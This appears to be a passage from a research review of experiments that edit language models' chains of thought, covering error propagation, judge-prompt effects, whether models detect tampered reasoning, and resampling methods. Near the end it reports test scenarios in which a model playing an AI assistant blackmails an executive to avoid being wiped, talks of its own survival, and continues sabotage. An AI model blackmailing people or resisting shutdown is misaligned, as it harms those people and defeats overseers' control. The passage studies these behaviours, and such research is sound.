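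Jia and Mu nevertheless attribute 98.8 percent of the variation explained by a regression on 28,584 continuations to difficulty, and 0.8 percent to the type of edit. The regression put multistep arithmetic in its own difficulty level, which contained only numerical edits, so it couldn't separate the effect of hard arithmetic from the effect of changing the numbers in it. When Jia and Mu placed all BBH tasks in one level, difficulty still accounted for 97.1 percent of the explained variation. Difficulty matters more across the whole dataset, but for a particular task the choice of edit can change the result completely.

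Comparing subjects within MMLU is a better test of difficulty because the question format and the edits were the same throughout. Gemma's error propagation ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in global facts. It was 52.2 percent in college mathematics, where the model's accuracy was only 36 percent.

Guessing may account for part of this. The experimenters kept only questions the model had answered correctly, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Suppose the model reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. For an accuracy of 0.36, *k* is about 0.15, and about 59 percent of the correct answers are guesses. Almost any disturbance could change a guess. A control with harmless rewordings would show how often that happens.

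Jia and Mu have some evidence that models took up the inserted content. They measured what share of the tokens introduced in the damaged step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, 38 percent did when the error propagated and 27 percent when the model bypassed it. On MMLU, the figures were only 3.8 and 1.9 percent. The difference is in the direction expected if models used the inserted content, but it doesn't show that most of the wrong answers on MMLU came from the inserted claims.

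Llama was extremely deferential in one test. When the experimenters inserted a sentence on GSM8K stating that the answer was definitely some wrong number, Llama stopped writing in 97.7 percent of cases, as though the problem were finished. It had accepted the claim without reasoning from it. Jia and Mu counted these empty continuations as error propagation but left them out of their main results.

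Early errors propagated in 33.5 percent of cases and late ones in 22.5 percent, possibly because a late edit leaves more of the correct reasoning in place. The size of a numerical error made little difference. Adding 1 to a number gave a propagation rate of 68.1 percent on multistep arithmetic and 6.1 percent on GSM8K, while doubling it gave 66.4 and 5.9 percent. This seems to conflict with the large effect of size that Yee and colleagues found, but doubling a small number is much less conspicuous than adding 101 to it.

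### What counts as a repair

The bypass and repair figures all depend on how responses are classified. Jia and Mu first used a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of repair. The rule sometimes matched those words in the inserted text, and it missed cases in which a model simply calculated the right result. They then gave the ambiguous cases to Claude Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. This change alone raised Gemma's bypass rate on GSM8K from 41 to 94.5 percent.

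The judge's instructions matter even more. The researchers had the judge use four different prompts to relabel the 15,336 continuations in which the error hadn't propagated. The judge labeled 4.0 percent of them as bypass when the prompt defined bypass strictly, and 89.2 percent as bypass when it defined repair strictly.

The main difficulty arises when a model silently uses the correct value, as in the "not true" example. The prompt behind the published figures told the judge to count this as repair, on the grounds that the model had corrected the error through its calculation. The text doesn't show whether the model noticed the error, but its internal activity might. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity predicted whether its reasoning was correct far better than the text did, scoring 0.95 against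 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Jia and Mu base their main conclusions on error propagation because it stayed the same under all four prompts. But the judge never saw the continuations they had already labeled as error propagation, so changing the prompt could not have affected it. The agreement between prompts therefore doesn't show whether those labels were right.

In a more informative check, two people independently labeled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the existing labels, and they agreed on 97.4 percent. Their joint verdict matched the published three-way label in 76.0 percent of cases. Most of the disagreement came from the 119 continuations published as repair, 86 of which the annotators labeled silent bypass. On the cases where the researchers compared all four prompts, the prompt with the strict definition of repair matched the annotators most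 often, at 84 percent, compared with 63 percent for the prompt that produced the published labels.

The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so these figures overstate the disagreement in the full dataset. Still, the published repair rates are probably too high. The annotators almost always agreed with the labels for Gemma on GSM8K, so its high bypass rate looks reliable. Nobody checked the DeepSeek distill's 46 percent repair rate on MMLU by hand, so the real difference between the two could be much smaller.

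In a random sample of 25 continuations from BBH, the hardest set, the annotators also found less error propagation than the published labels showed, with six cases instead of 11. The difference arose because the program that extracted the answers had misread them, often by picking up a stray "A" from the text, and had marked right answers as wrong. The annotators' rate on BBH was 24 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 43 percent. On MMLU they counted four cases in 27, or 15 percent. The order of the three question sets is unchanged, but this sample is too small to confirm that errors propagate more on BBH than on MMLU.

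These scoring failures occurred on tasks whose answers are words or letters. Several of the BBH tasks with the highest published rates have such answers, including geometric shapes at 96.8 percent, so those rates need checking. The rate for multistep arithmetic should be more reliable because its answers are numbers, though the annotators didn't check the numerical edits in that task.

Jia and Mu also looked for the three responses in Gemma's internal activity. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, to predict each continuation's label. The best probe was right 75.3 percent of the time, about eight points more than always choosing the most common label. The same method had reached 99.9 percent with labels from the keyword rule, because those labels were closely tied to the type of edit and the probe could learn to recognize the edit. On about 200 continuations that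 a person had labeled, a probe for bypass was right 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for calling every continuation bypass. The accuracy of probes trained on the judge's labels can't show whether those labels are correct.

The researchers also tried to turn one response into another by changing the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. Steering along a single direction from a probe had no more effect than steering in a random direction, and steering along eight directions at once changed only 14 of 57 cases of error propagation. This suggests that the probes had mostly found activity that predicts the model's response rather than activity that causes it.

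Results from other tests of reasoning also depend on how the transcripts are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) covers 10,276 cases in which a misleading hint had changed a model's answer. Three automatic methods for deciding whether the model had acknowledged the hint gave acknowledgment rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent on the same transcripts. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked first of 12 under one method and seventh under another.

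### When the repaired text produces the answer

Jia and Mu claim that if a model recovers from an inserted error, its written reasoning did not determine the answer. Even with perfect labels, this doesn't follow when the model has repaired the error.

In the apples example, a model that repairs the damaged step may take its answer directly from the corrected sum. The text as a whole could then have determined the answer, even though the damaged step didn't.

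Let *q* be the question, *e* the chain up to and including the damaged step, *r* whatever the model writes next and *a* the original answer. Then

P(*a* | *q*, *e*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *q*, *e*) · P(*a* | *q*, *e*, *r*).

The experiment measures the left side. This can be close to 1 because the model gives the answer *a* whatever it has written, so the text does not affect the answer. It can also be because the model nearly always writes a correction that leads to *a*, while a different *r* would have led to a different answer. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to make a second edit, for example by changing the 8 to a 9 after the model writes "5 + 3 = 8" and checking whether the answer becomes 9.

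The same problem arises in some cases of silent bypass. If the experimenter damages a step a quarter of the way through, the model still writes most of its reasoning afterward, and the answer may depend on those later steps. Bypass then shows only that the model could do without the damaged step. The claim that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning is most convincing when the model answers almost immediately after the edit, as when it follows "5 + 7 = 12" only with the statement that she has 8 apples.

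### Reasoning models under seven kinds of edit

Repair matters most for reasoning models, which often stop to question what they have written. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 math problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and made one of seven edits:

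- adding a correct next step written by another model
- paraphrasing all the reasoning so far
- scattering random characters through the latest step
- replacing the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a false mathematical fact
- replacing the latest step with the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic

The model then continued each edited chain eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer.

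Most models recovered from nearly all the edits. After one wrong step in the logic problems, accuracy ranged from 94 to almost 100 percent in eight of the models and was 63 percent in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters. After five wrong steps, separated by paragraphs of the model's own reasoning, the two strongest models still got 99 percent right, while the smallest fell to 46 percent. Early edits did more harm than late ones, as in Jia and Mu's experiments. However, even the smallest model could solve every problem, so most were probably easy for the larger models, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that errors propagate least on easy problems.

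The edits caused large changes in the text that the final answers don't show. A language model classified the 20 sentences after each edit by whether they expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. In unedited chains, 15.3 percent of sentences did. The share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. After the Wikipedia paragraph, which was about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and that it should refocus. This shows that the model noticed irrelevant text, but not that it suspected tampering. Even a correct step inserted from another model could make the model stop and check.

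The models also wrote more when recovering. On average, the Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the length of the reasoning, and a wrong step made it roughly 40 to 70 percent longer. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus inflates these averages because it wrote about five times as much as before even when the added step was correct. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, wrote 167 percent more after the Wikipedia text but only 16 percent more after a wrong step.

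von Recum and colleagues argue that doubt is central to recovery. Their main evidence is that paraphrasing had the opposite effect to the other edits. It cut expressions of doubt to about half the usual rate, shortened the reasoning of several models by around 60 percent when done early, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. That fits the idea that written doubts help the model reach its answer. But a check of 100 paraphrases from each subject found that 7 percent in math and 8 percent in logic had not kept the reasoning equivalent, so lost content may explain part of the drop.

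A more direct test gave weaker support. The researchers added the word "Wait" after each edit in the logic problems to prompt the model to reconsider. This raised robustness by up to 20.5 percentage points when it followed the opening of an unrelated chain of thought, but by less than one point when it followed a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so they had little room to improve, and it remains unclear how much written doubt contributes to recovery from actual errors. A model can also express doubt without repairing an error, and the researchers didn't sort individual continuations into bypass, repair and error propagation.

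Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a response that those three labels don't cover. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a chain of thought with an arithmetic error, placed it at the start of a model's thinking section and let the model finish. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. The model carried this error through to the end of its thinking, where it concluded that Janet makes $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

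On GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer after their thinking ended in a wrong result in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent. Another model, Qwen3-4B, made open corrections in 42.7 percent of cases on GSM8K and 81.9 percent on a set of harder competition problems. The low rate of open correction in the R1 models contrasts with the frequent doubt that von Recum and colleagues found in models from the same family. One reason may be that Phan and colleagues inserted the error before the model had written anything of its own.

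Phan and colleagues believe that the models detected the error internally and corrected it without saying so. The models could instead have solved the problem again while writing the final answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the damaged reasoning, and the pattern persisted. But reasoning about a word problem usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a model could still solve the problem again from those. Whatever the explanation, in the duck problem an experimenter who read only the thinking section would record error propagation, while one who scored only the final answer would record a stable answer.

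## Direct tests of whether models notice edits to their reasoning

A transcript shows how a model responded to an inserted error, but rarely whether the model realized someone else had written it. Several studies from 2026 asked models directly.

A model can notice an edit in different ways. Suppose its reasoning is edited to read "5 + 7 = 12" when the problem gives 5 and 3. The model may see the error and correct it as it might correct one of its own, suspect that someone tampered with its reasoning, or return to its usual answer without mentioning the step.

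Reasoning models often correct themselves in ordinary use, so an experiment that prompts a correction still reveals something about how they normally reason. But a model that suspects tampering is in a situation it wouldn't normally meet, and it might change its answer because it infers that researchers are testing it. Drifting back to the usual answer raises answer stability, whatever the cause.

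### Verdicts on altered chains

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open-weight reasoning models suspected tampering. The models were GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam set) and the 2025 AIME, a high-school math competition. The researchers used six edits:

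- inserting an irrelevant sentence
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half of the chain
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing the whole chain
- replacing the chain with another model's chain for the same problem

To test detection, they altered a random half of the chains, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50 percent. The prompt warned that someone had access to the model's chain of thought and might have changed it. In one version, the model received a complete chain and immediately gave its verdict. In the other, it received the first half of a chain, finished the reasoning, answered the question and then gave its verdict.

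Accuracy was usually only modestly, and often not significantly, above 50 percent. Even when the second half of the chain was missing, most results on GPQA and MMLU-Pro were not significantly better than guessing. With about 200 questions in each set, a score above roughly 57 percent would have been significant. A model that raised no false alarms could reach 57 percent by catching one altered chain in seven, so these results don't rule out occasional detection. Scores on AIME were higher, but that set has only 30 problems, so a score must reach about 68 percent to be significant.

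Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. The models made no comment on chains that were missing their second half or came from another model. Unwarned models do react to text that plainly doesn't belong, such as the Wikipedia paragraphs that von Recum and colleagues inserted, but they can do so without suspecting tampering.

Napa and colleagues treat the half-chain version as a test of whether models notice tampering while reasoning. However, their scoring program read only the verdict in the final output, so it would have missed cases where a model's reasoning expressed suspicion but its final output reported no tampering.

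The models detected edits about as well in other models' chains as in their own, with no significant differences on MMLU-Pro. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were spotting abnormal reasoning in general and that self-awareness played no role. This is plausible, but the test is weak because the models detected so few edits in either case that a small advantage on their own text would be hard to see. The prompt also told the model when a chain came from another model, so the instructions differed between the two cases.

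Swapping in another model's chain tests more directly whether a model recognizes its own reasoning, and here too accuracy was modest at best. Two of the published successes depended on answer letters. Qwen flagged one chain because its labels for options B, C and D didn't match the question, and another because its reasoning supported option D but its conclusion named C. The other model had probably seen the options in a different order. If so, the swap introduced an inconsistency unrelated to style or authorship, and the detection rates may overstate how well models recognize another model's reasoning.

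### Finding the altered step

In another test, Napa and colleagues altered one step in every chain, told the model what kind of change to look for, and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models located an inserted sentence between 42.5 percent (GPT-OSS) and 89.5 percent (Qwen) of the time. They located deleted and paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time.

The inserted sentence was always the same statement about the Amazon rainforest and the climate, which stands out in a history or statistics problem. The researchers also tried a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning, this time asking only whether the chain had been altered. Accuracy was below 50 percent in every case, even though a model that noticed nothing should score about 50 percent. Missing verdicts might explain the low scores if the scoring program counted them as wrong.

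The failures on deleted and paraphrased steps are less informative. Reasoning models write long, repetitive chains, so removing a redundant step may leave nothing for any reader to find. A good paraphrase also leaves little trace. Some of the rare successes came from chains with an obvious pattern. For example, Kimi found one deletion because the chain discussed options A through G and then skipped to I.

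None of the six edits is a simple false step, such as an arithmetic error, so the study tests whether models suspect tampering more than whether they catch errors. Its low detection rates therefore don't conflict with the high repair rates that some models showed in the transcript studies. The study also gives little evidence on whether suspicion changes a model's answer. Kimi once flagged the Amazon sentence and still answered the question correctly.

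Napa and colleagues cite only one earlier study of this question, an informal one from 2025 by Cywiński and colleagues. By their account, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B rarely flagged edits to their reasoning on math problems but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted instructions or affected decisions.

### Detection and resistance

The earlier experiment with indie games and blockbusters is part of a larger test by Wang and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute. The test measured prefill awareness, their term for a model's ability to recognize inserted text. It used 1,527 harmless choices, such as tea or coffee. They avoided serious topics because a model that rejects an inserted plan to seize power may be objecting to the plan rather than recognizing that it was inserted. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it chose the same option in all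 seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text arguing for the model's preferred option in some trials and for the other option in the rest.

They measured detection and resistance separately. For detection, they asked the model after its response whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and required an immediate answer. For resistance, another model judged whether the response's outcome differed from what the inserted text was leading toward.

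Opus 4.5 resisted in 48.6 percent of cases when the inserted text was a passage of thinking that argued against its preference. Its balanced detection accuracy was 67.6 percent, which is the average of how often it flagged edited text and how often it accepted unedited text. It accepted all the unedited text, so it flagged about 35 percent of the edited text.

Across models, types of insertion and directions of argument, detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08). But this compares overall rates in different settings, so the two could still be related within one model. For Opus 4.5 with edited thinking, the published rates imply roughly this breakdown:

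| | Resisted the inserted argument | Went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as inserted | 24% | 11% |
| Did not flag it | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 resisted in about two thirds of the cases it flagged and in fewer than 40 percent of the others. This doesn't show that recognizing the edit made it resist, because it was asked about tampering only after it had answered. Resisting may instead have made the edit easier to detect, since a model that resisted could see reasoning that favored one option followed by an answer that named the other. Opus 4.5 cited this mismatch as evidence of tampering in one case, where its thinking had leaned toward saltwater but its answer was "Freshwater".

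### Style and preference

To find out what the models were responding to, Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. This multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag the text by 4.7, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference, which multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception on detection, which depended on the direction of the argument rather than the style.

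This is partly reassuring for perturbation experiments because it suggests that fluent text in a foreign style doesn't, by itself, push a model back to its usual answer. Yee and colleagues did make models recover more often by adding garbled characters to math solutions, but such characters are a much cruder signal.

Resistance alone doesn't show that a model recognized the edit. A model that firmly prefers indie games can answer from that preference whatever the inserted text argues, much as a model that can add 5 and 3 internally can ignore "5 + 7 = 12" in its reasoning. Opus 4.5 resisted more on questions it had answered more consistently, but its detection rate hardly changed. Resistance is a confound if the model would have followed the same argument had it arisen in its own reasoning, but not if a firm preference made the answer independent of the inserted text. Wang and colleagues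 acknowledge that these explanations are hard to tell apart using behavior alone.

A model can detect text inserted into its reasoning even when the text comes from the same model. In the main test, Opus 4.5 wrote the inserted passages, under instructions to argue for a particular option. When the researchers also gave it five of its ordinary responses to imitate, its detection of edited thinking fell from 34 to 6 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, detection fell from 89 to 4 percent. Resistance also fell, but by less, so authorship cues may have some influence on it.

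Opus 4.5 also often rejected inserted text without recognizing it as inserted. On a separate set of questions about ethics and power-seeking, it resisted edited thinking 86.8 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the edits was only 52.7 percent. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one example, the inserted passage suggested that a frustrating trip to renew a driver's license might be more pleasant than an uneventful one. Opus 4.5 wrote that this was overthinking the question and chose the uneventful trip.

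### Imitation thinking and hidden tags

The mock reasoning block that Wang and colleagues used with closed models may have revealed the edits, because Opus 4.5 rarely writes such a block when answering a casual question. The researchers had another model classify the reasons Opus 4.5 gave for its verdicts. In 97 percent of the cases with edited thinking, those reasons included an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that opened the block. Editing the native reasoning of an open-weight model does not leave this clue.

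The tag may not fully explain the result, because the published examples of unedited responses contain the same kind of block and Opus 4.5 flagged none of its unedited responses in the main test. The reasons a model gives for its verdict may also differ from the verdict's actual causes. Even so, the 67.6 percent figure is weak evidence about how well Opus 4.5 would detect edits to its real chain of thought.

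A different artifact affected tests in which models judged whole transcripts. Inspect, the software that ran these tests, had attached hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but Opus 4.5 received them and sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written the messages. With the tags present, its attribution rate on chat transcripts rose from 10 to 34 percent. On software tasks it fell from 51 to 43 percent, but that drop could be due to chance because each condition had only 47 transcripts.

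Some models also judged authorship by quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim transcripts as their own when the software task had succeeded. Gemini reported that it remembered the whole thinking process behind a solution written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If models judge their reasoning the same way, inserting a mistake could make a model disown a passage simply because it is wrong. Its answer would then be weak evidence of whether it recognized foreign text.

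### Why the results differ

Napa and colleagues found that models detected few edits, while Wang and colleagues describe prefill awareness as substantial in frontier models. Much of the difference comes from which models they tested. In the preference test, only three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash detected edits at rates clearly above zero. The open-weight models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never did, which is consistent with Napa and colleagues' weak results for other open-weight models.

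A model can score low even if it can distinguish inserted text from its own. DeepSeek V3 never flagged inserted text that Wang and colleagues had rewritten in pirate dialect, but it may have tended to claim any text in its own turn.

The edits also differed in how many clues they gave the models about authorship. A missing step in a long technical argument leaves few, while a first-person passage supporting something contrary to the model's preferences has both a style and an opinion that the model can compare with its own.

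The results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 had to give its verdict immediately in the main preference test, but when it could reason first, its balanced accuracy on edited thinking reached 96 percent. When the question didn't mention a prefill attack, accuracy fell in every setting. Warning Opus 4.5 before it read the inserted text raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. A warning therefore makes suspicion easier to observe, but it also changes the behavior that a perturbation experiment tries to measure.

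The two studies largely agree that models rarely mention tampering unless they are warned or asked about it. Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue conversations in which one of the assistant's messages had been replaced. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its continuations. Yet when the researchers asked for suspicion ratings, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time.

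In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) similarly found that 19 open-weight models rarely said that their answers had been edited. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 percent of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1 percent overall included any mention of a substitution. Models instead attributed the word to a typo, the user's question or, in one case, an attempt to be playful.

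The models had difficulty reporting the edits accurately because the program also replaced "the" in their comments about the problem, and most replies became incoherent or focused excessively on the odd word. But all 19 models became less certain of their next words after the replacements, including those that hardly ever remarked on them, so a model can react to an edit without mentioning it.

An experiment in *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) suggests why models might recognize inserted text only when asked. The researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a request and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When the request was to think of a food and the inserted opening was "Haggis is", the model correctly reported a prefill. The researchers then replaced the model's stored internal activity for that request with the activity from a request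 to describe haggis. The model stopped reporting the prefill, even when they made the replacement after it had finished the answer, just before it gave its verdict.

The model seems to have compared the text with its earlier intention only when it needed to report on the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that these reports relied on different internal activity from the measure of surprise that affects how confidently the model continues unfamiliar text. This fits the distinction between reacting to an edit and reporting it, though the evidence comes from one older model and very simple requests.

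Most perturbation experiments neither warn models about tampering nor ask them about it. Explicitly stated suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain much of the answer stability the experiments report, at least for models like these. Silent effects are harder to rule out, because a model may process an edited passage differently from its own text without saying so in its output.

### Models these studies leave out

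The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that Wang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Napa and colleagues used only open-weight models available by May 2026. Neither study covers GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a related test on Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, checking whether they would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may have objected to the sabotage, recognized that it hadn't started it, or both, but the continuation rate can't distinguish these possibilities.

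Napa and colleagues suspect that proprietary frontier models would be best at detecting edits to their reasoning, but they couldn't test those models because outsiders can't edit their reasoning.

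## Comparisons of inserted text with text the model would write itself

A model that never mentions an edit may still treat the inserted sentence differently from its own sentences. Training shapes a model's predictions on the texts it sees, which for reasoning models include their own chains of thought. If an experimenter inserts a sentence that the model would almost never write at that point, the model has to continue from a context that its training barely covered. Its behavior there is weak evidence of how it behaves after sentences it normally writes.

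Let *h* be the question and the reasoning so far, *s*′ an inserted sentence and *a* an answer. The experiment measures P(*a* | *h*, *s*′). To find out how much an idea matters in the model's ordinary reasoning, a researcher instead needs the average of P(*a* | *h*, *s*) over the sentences *s* the model itself would use to express that idea at that point. The inserted sentence's effect will be too small if the model ignores or overwrites it, and too large if it confuses the model, as some kinds of filler did.

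### Errors in both directions

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found large effects from inserting text unrelated to the problem. They tested 15 open-weight reasoning models on problems that each model could solve. They cut off a model's reasoning at one of five points and pasted in the first fifth of a chain that the same model had written for a different problem. On math problems that all 15 models normally solved every time, the models recovered 74.9 percent of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best math scores of the group, recovered only 33.4 percent of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller and weaker model, recovered 98.4 percent.

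The pasted text made no claims about the problem, so the wrong answers mostly reflect how easily each model is distracted. Judging by the answers alone, AM-Thinking-32B would appear to depend heavily on its reasoning and Qwen3-1.7B hardly at all. Distraction did the most harm at the start of the chain, where models usually restate the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original reasoning, average recovery rose above 83.5 percent for 13 of the 15 models.

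von Recum and colleagues saw much better recovery, even from the opening of an unrelated chain, so the size of this effect varies with the models and the passages. In their experiments too, however, neutral text lowered accuracy more than false steps did.

Models can also fail to use foreign text that is correct. Li and Goyal gave ten models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems that each had solved at most once in eight attempts. Even with this help, no model's success rate exceeded 9.2 percent on the math problems that were this hard for all ten. Some models rejected a correct answer that the inserted text contained. By contrast, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found that as little as 20 percent of a stronger model's chain significantly improved a weaker model's results on competition math, even when the two models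 came from different companies. Foreign text can evidently help, distract or do nothing, and an experimenter can't tell in advance which.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Macar and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by having the model write the replacement text. They resample from just before a chosen sentence, so each continuation opens with a sentence the model itself generates at that point, and compare the outcomes of the continuations.

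Their main test case comes from earlier Anthropic research on blackmail. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. It reads emails revealing that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Sometimes the model threatens to expose him. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Another language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

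They define the importance of a sentence *S*ᵢ as

importance(*S*ᵢ) = D_KL[ p(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ p(*A*) ].

Here p(*A*) is the distribution of outcomes when *S*ᵢ stays in place, and p(*A*′) is the distribution when the model writes a new sentence *T*ᵢ instead. The condition *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ keeps only continuations in which *T*ᵢ differs in meaning from *S*ᵢ. To judge this, the researchers convert both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and require a similarity below the median. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q, Σ P(*x*) ln(P(*x*)/Q(*x*)), which is zero when P and Q are identical and grows the more they differ. If outcomes are classed only as blackmail or no blackmail, and a model blackmails 80 percent of the time with the sentence and 50 percent without it, the sentence's importance is about 0.22. The score doesn't show whether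 the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

Another of their experiments shows most clearly the advantage of resampling over counting which sentences accompany which answers. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99 percent of the time but had a very small effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. To limit computation, the researchers resampled only once from each sentence, but they used 500 chains for each version of a resume and averaged over groups of similar sentences. The largest effects were modest. On one resume, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. On another, noting that the question was only whether to interview him raised it by 7.5 points.

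A sentence the model would write itself can therefore also have a small effect, so if a handwritten sentence barely changes the outcome, its unfamiliarity to the model may not be the reason.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing one sentence often fails to remove its content because the model states the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this with a resilience score. They resample from the sentence, find the closest match in the new text, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. The score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

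Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds. Planning statements were harder to remove.

The researchers then calculated a stricter importance score:

importance++(*S*ᵢ) = D_KL[ p(*A*′ | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for all *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

The stricter score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns. The ordinary score was about the same for every category of sentence, but the stricter score differed between them. Sentences that formed a plan scored relatively high, while those about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. For two outcomes that start out equally likely, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that the model's talk of survival is more a rationalization of the blackmail than a cause of it, although they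 don't regard this as definitive.

The result for self-preservation is convincing, since models that never mentioned survival behaved almost the same. The result for planning is harder to interpret because the stricter score selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose 60 of 100 continuations end in blackmail and all 60 contain a plan to threaten Kyle, while the other 40 contain no such plan. Continuations without the plan would never end in blackmail, but this could be because writing the plan caused the blackmail or because an earlier remark about Kyle's affair had already determined the outcome and the plan only described it. A model can hardly send a blackmail email without writing down what it is going to send, so part of the high score for planning is a product of the method.

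### Four sources of the same thought

Macar and colleagues used the same approach to test whether handwritten edits understate the influence of the chain of thought. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail by raising a doubt, an ethical concern, a possible consequence, an alternative, a question or a reason to pause. They did the same in a related whistleblowing scenario. The sentences came from four sources:

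- the researchers, who wrote them by hand
- other models' chains of thought
- the same model's chains of thought, but from a different context
- the same model at that exact point, by resampling and keeping sentences with the intended meaning

They made these insertions at the five most important positions in each chain. Sentences from the first three sources, which are all off-policy, changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, with reductions of up to 100 percent. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

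Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect whatever their source, even when they were resampled. This is a useful check that resampling doesn't produce large effects for every kind of content.

The sentences from the same model's other chains had the right vocabulary and style but worked no better than the handwritten ones. Wang and colleagues similarly found that rewording an inserted passage had little consistent effect on whether models resisted it. If unfamiliarity matters here, it comes from how poorly the sentence fits its place in the chain rather than from who wrote it.

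Macar and colleagues also let an AI agent choose insertions with access to the probabilities the model assigned to them. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. They conclude that matching the model's overall distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens. But if handwritten sentences had less effect only because the model finds them unlikely, choosing more likely ones should have helped more. Something else about the resampled sentences may cause part of their effect.

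### Plans that shift without changing the outcome

In slides on the study, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy edits to the model ignoring or overwriting text that it treats as "not me" or "not relevant". Their data on what happens right after an insertion only partly support this. They compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 characters after it and sorted the responses by whether the model carried on as before, acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its course, or changed its plan. They repeated the test on problems from MATH, a set of competition math questions.

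| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Math: no effect | Math: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Other model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
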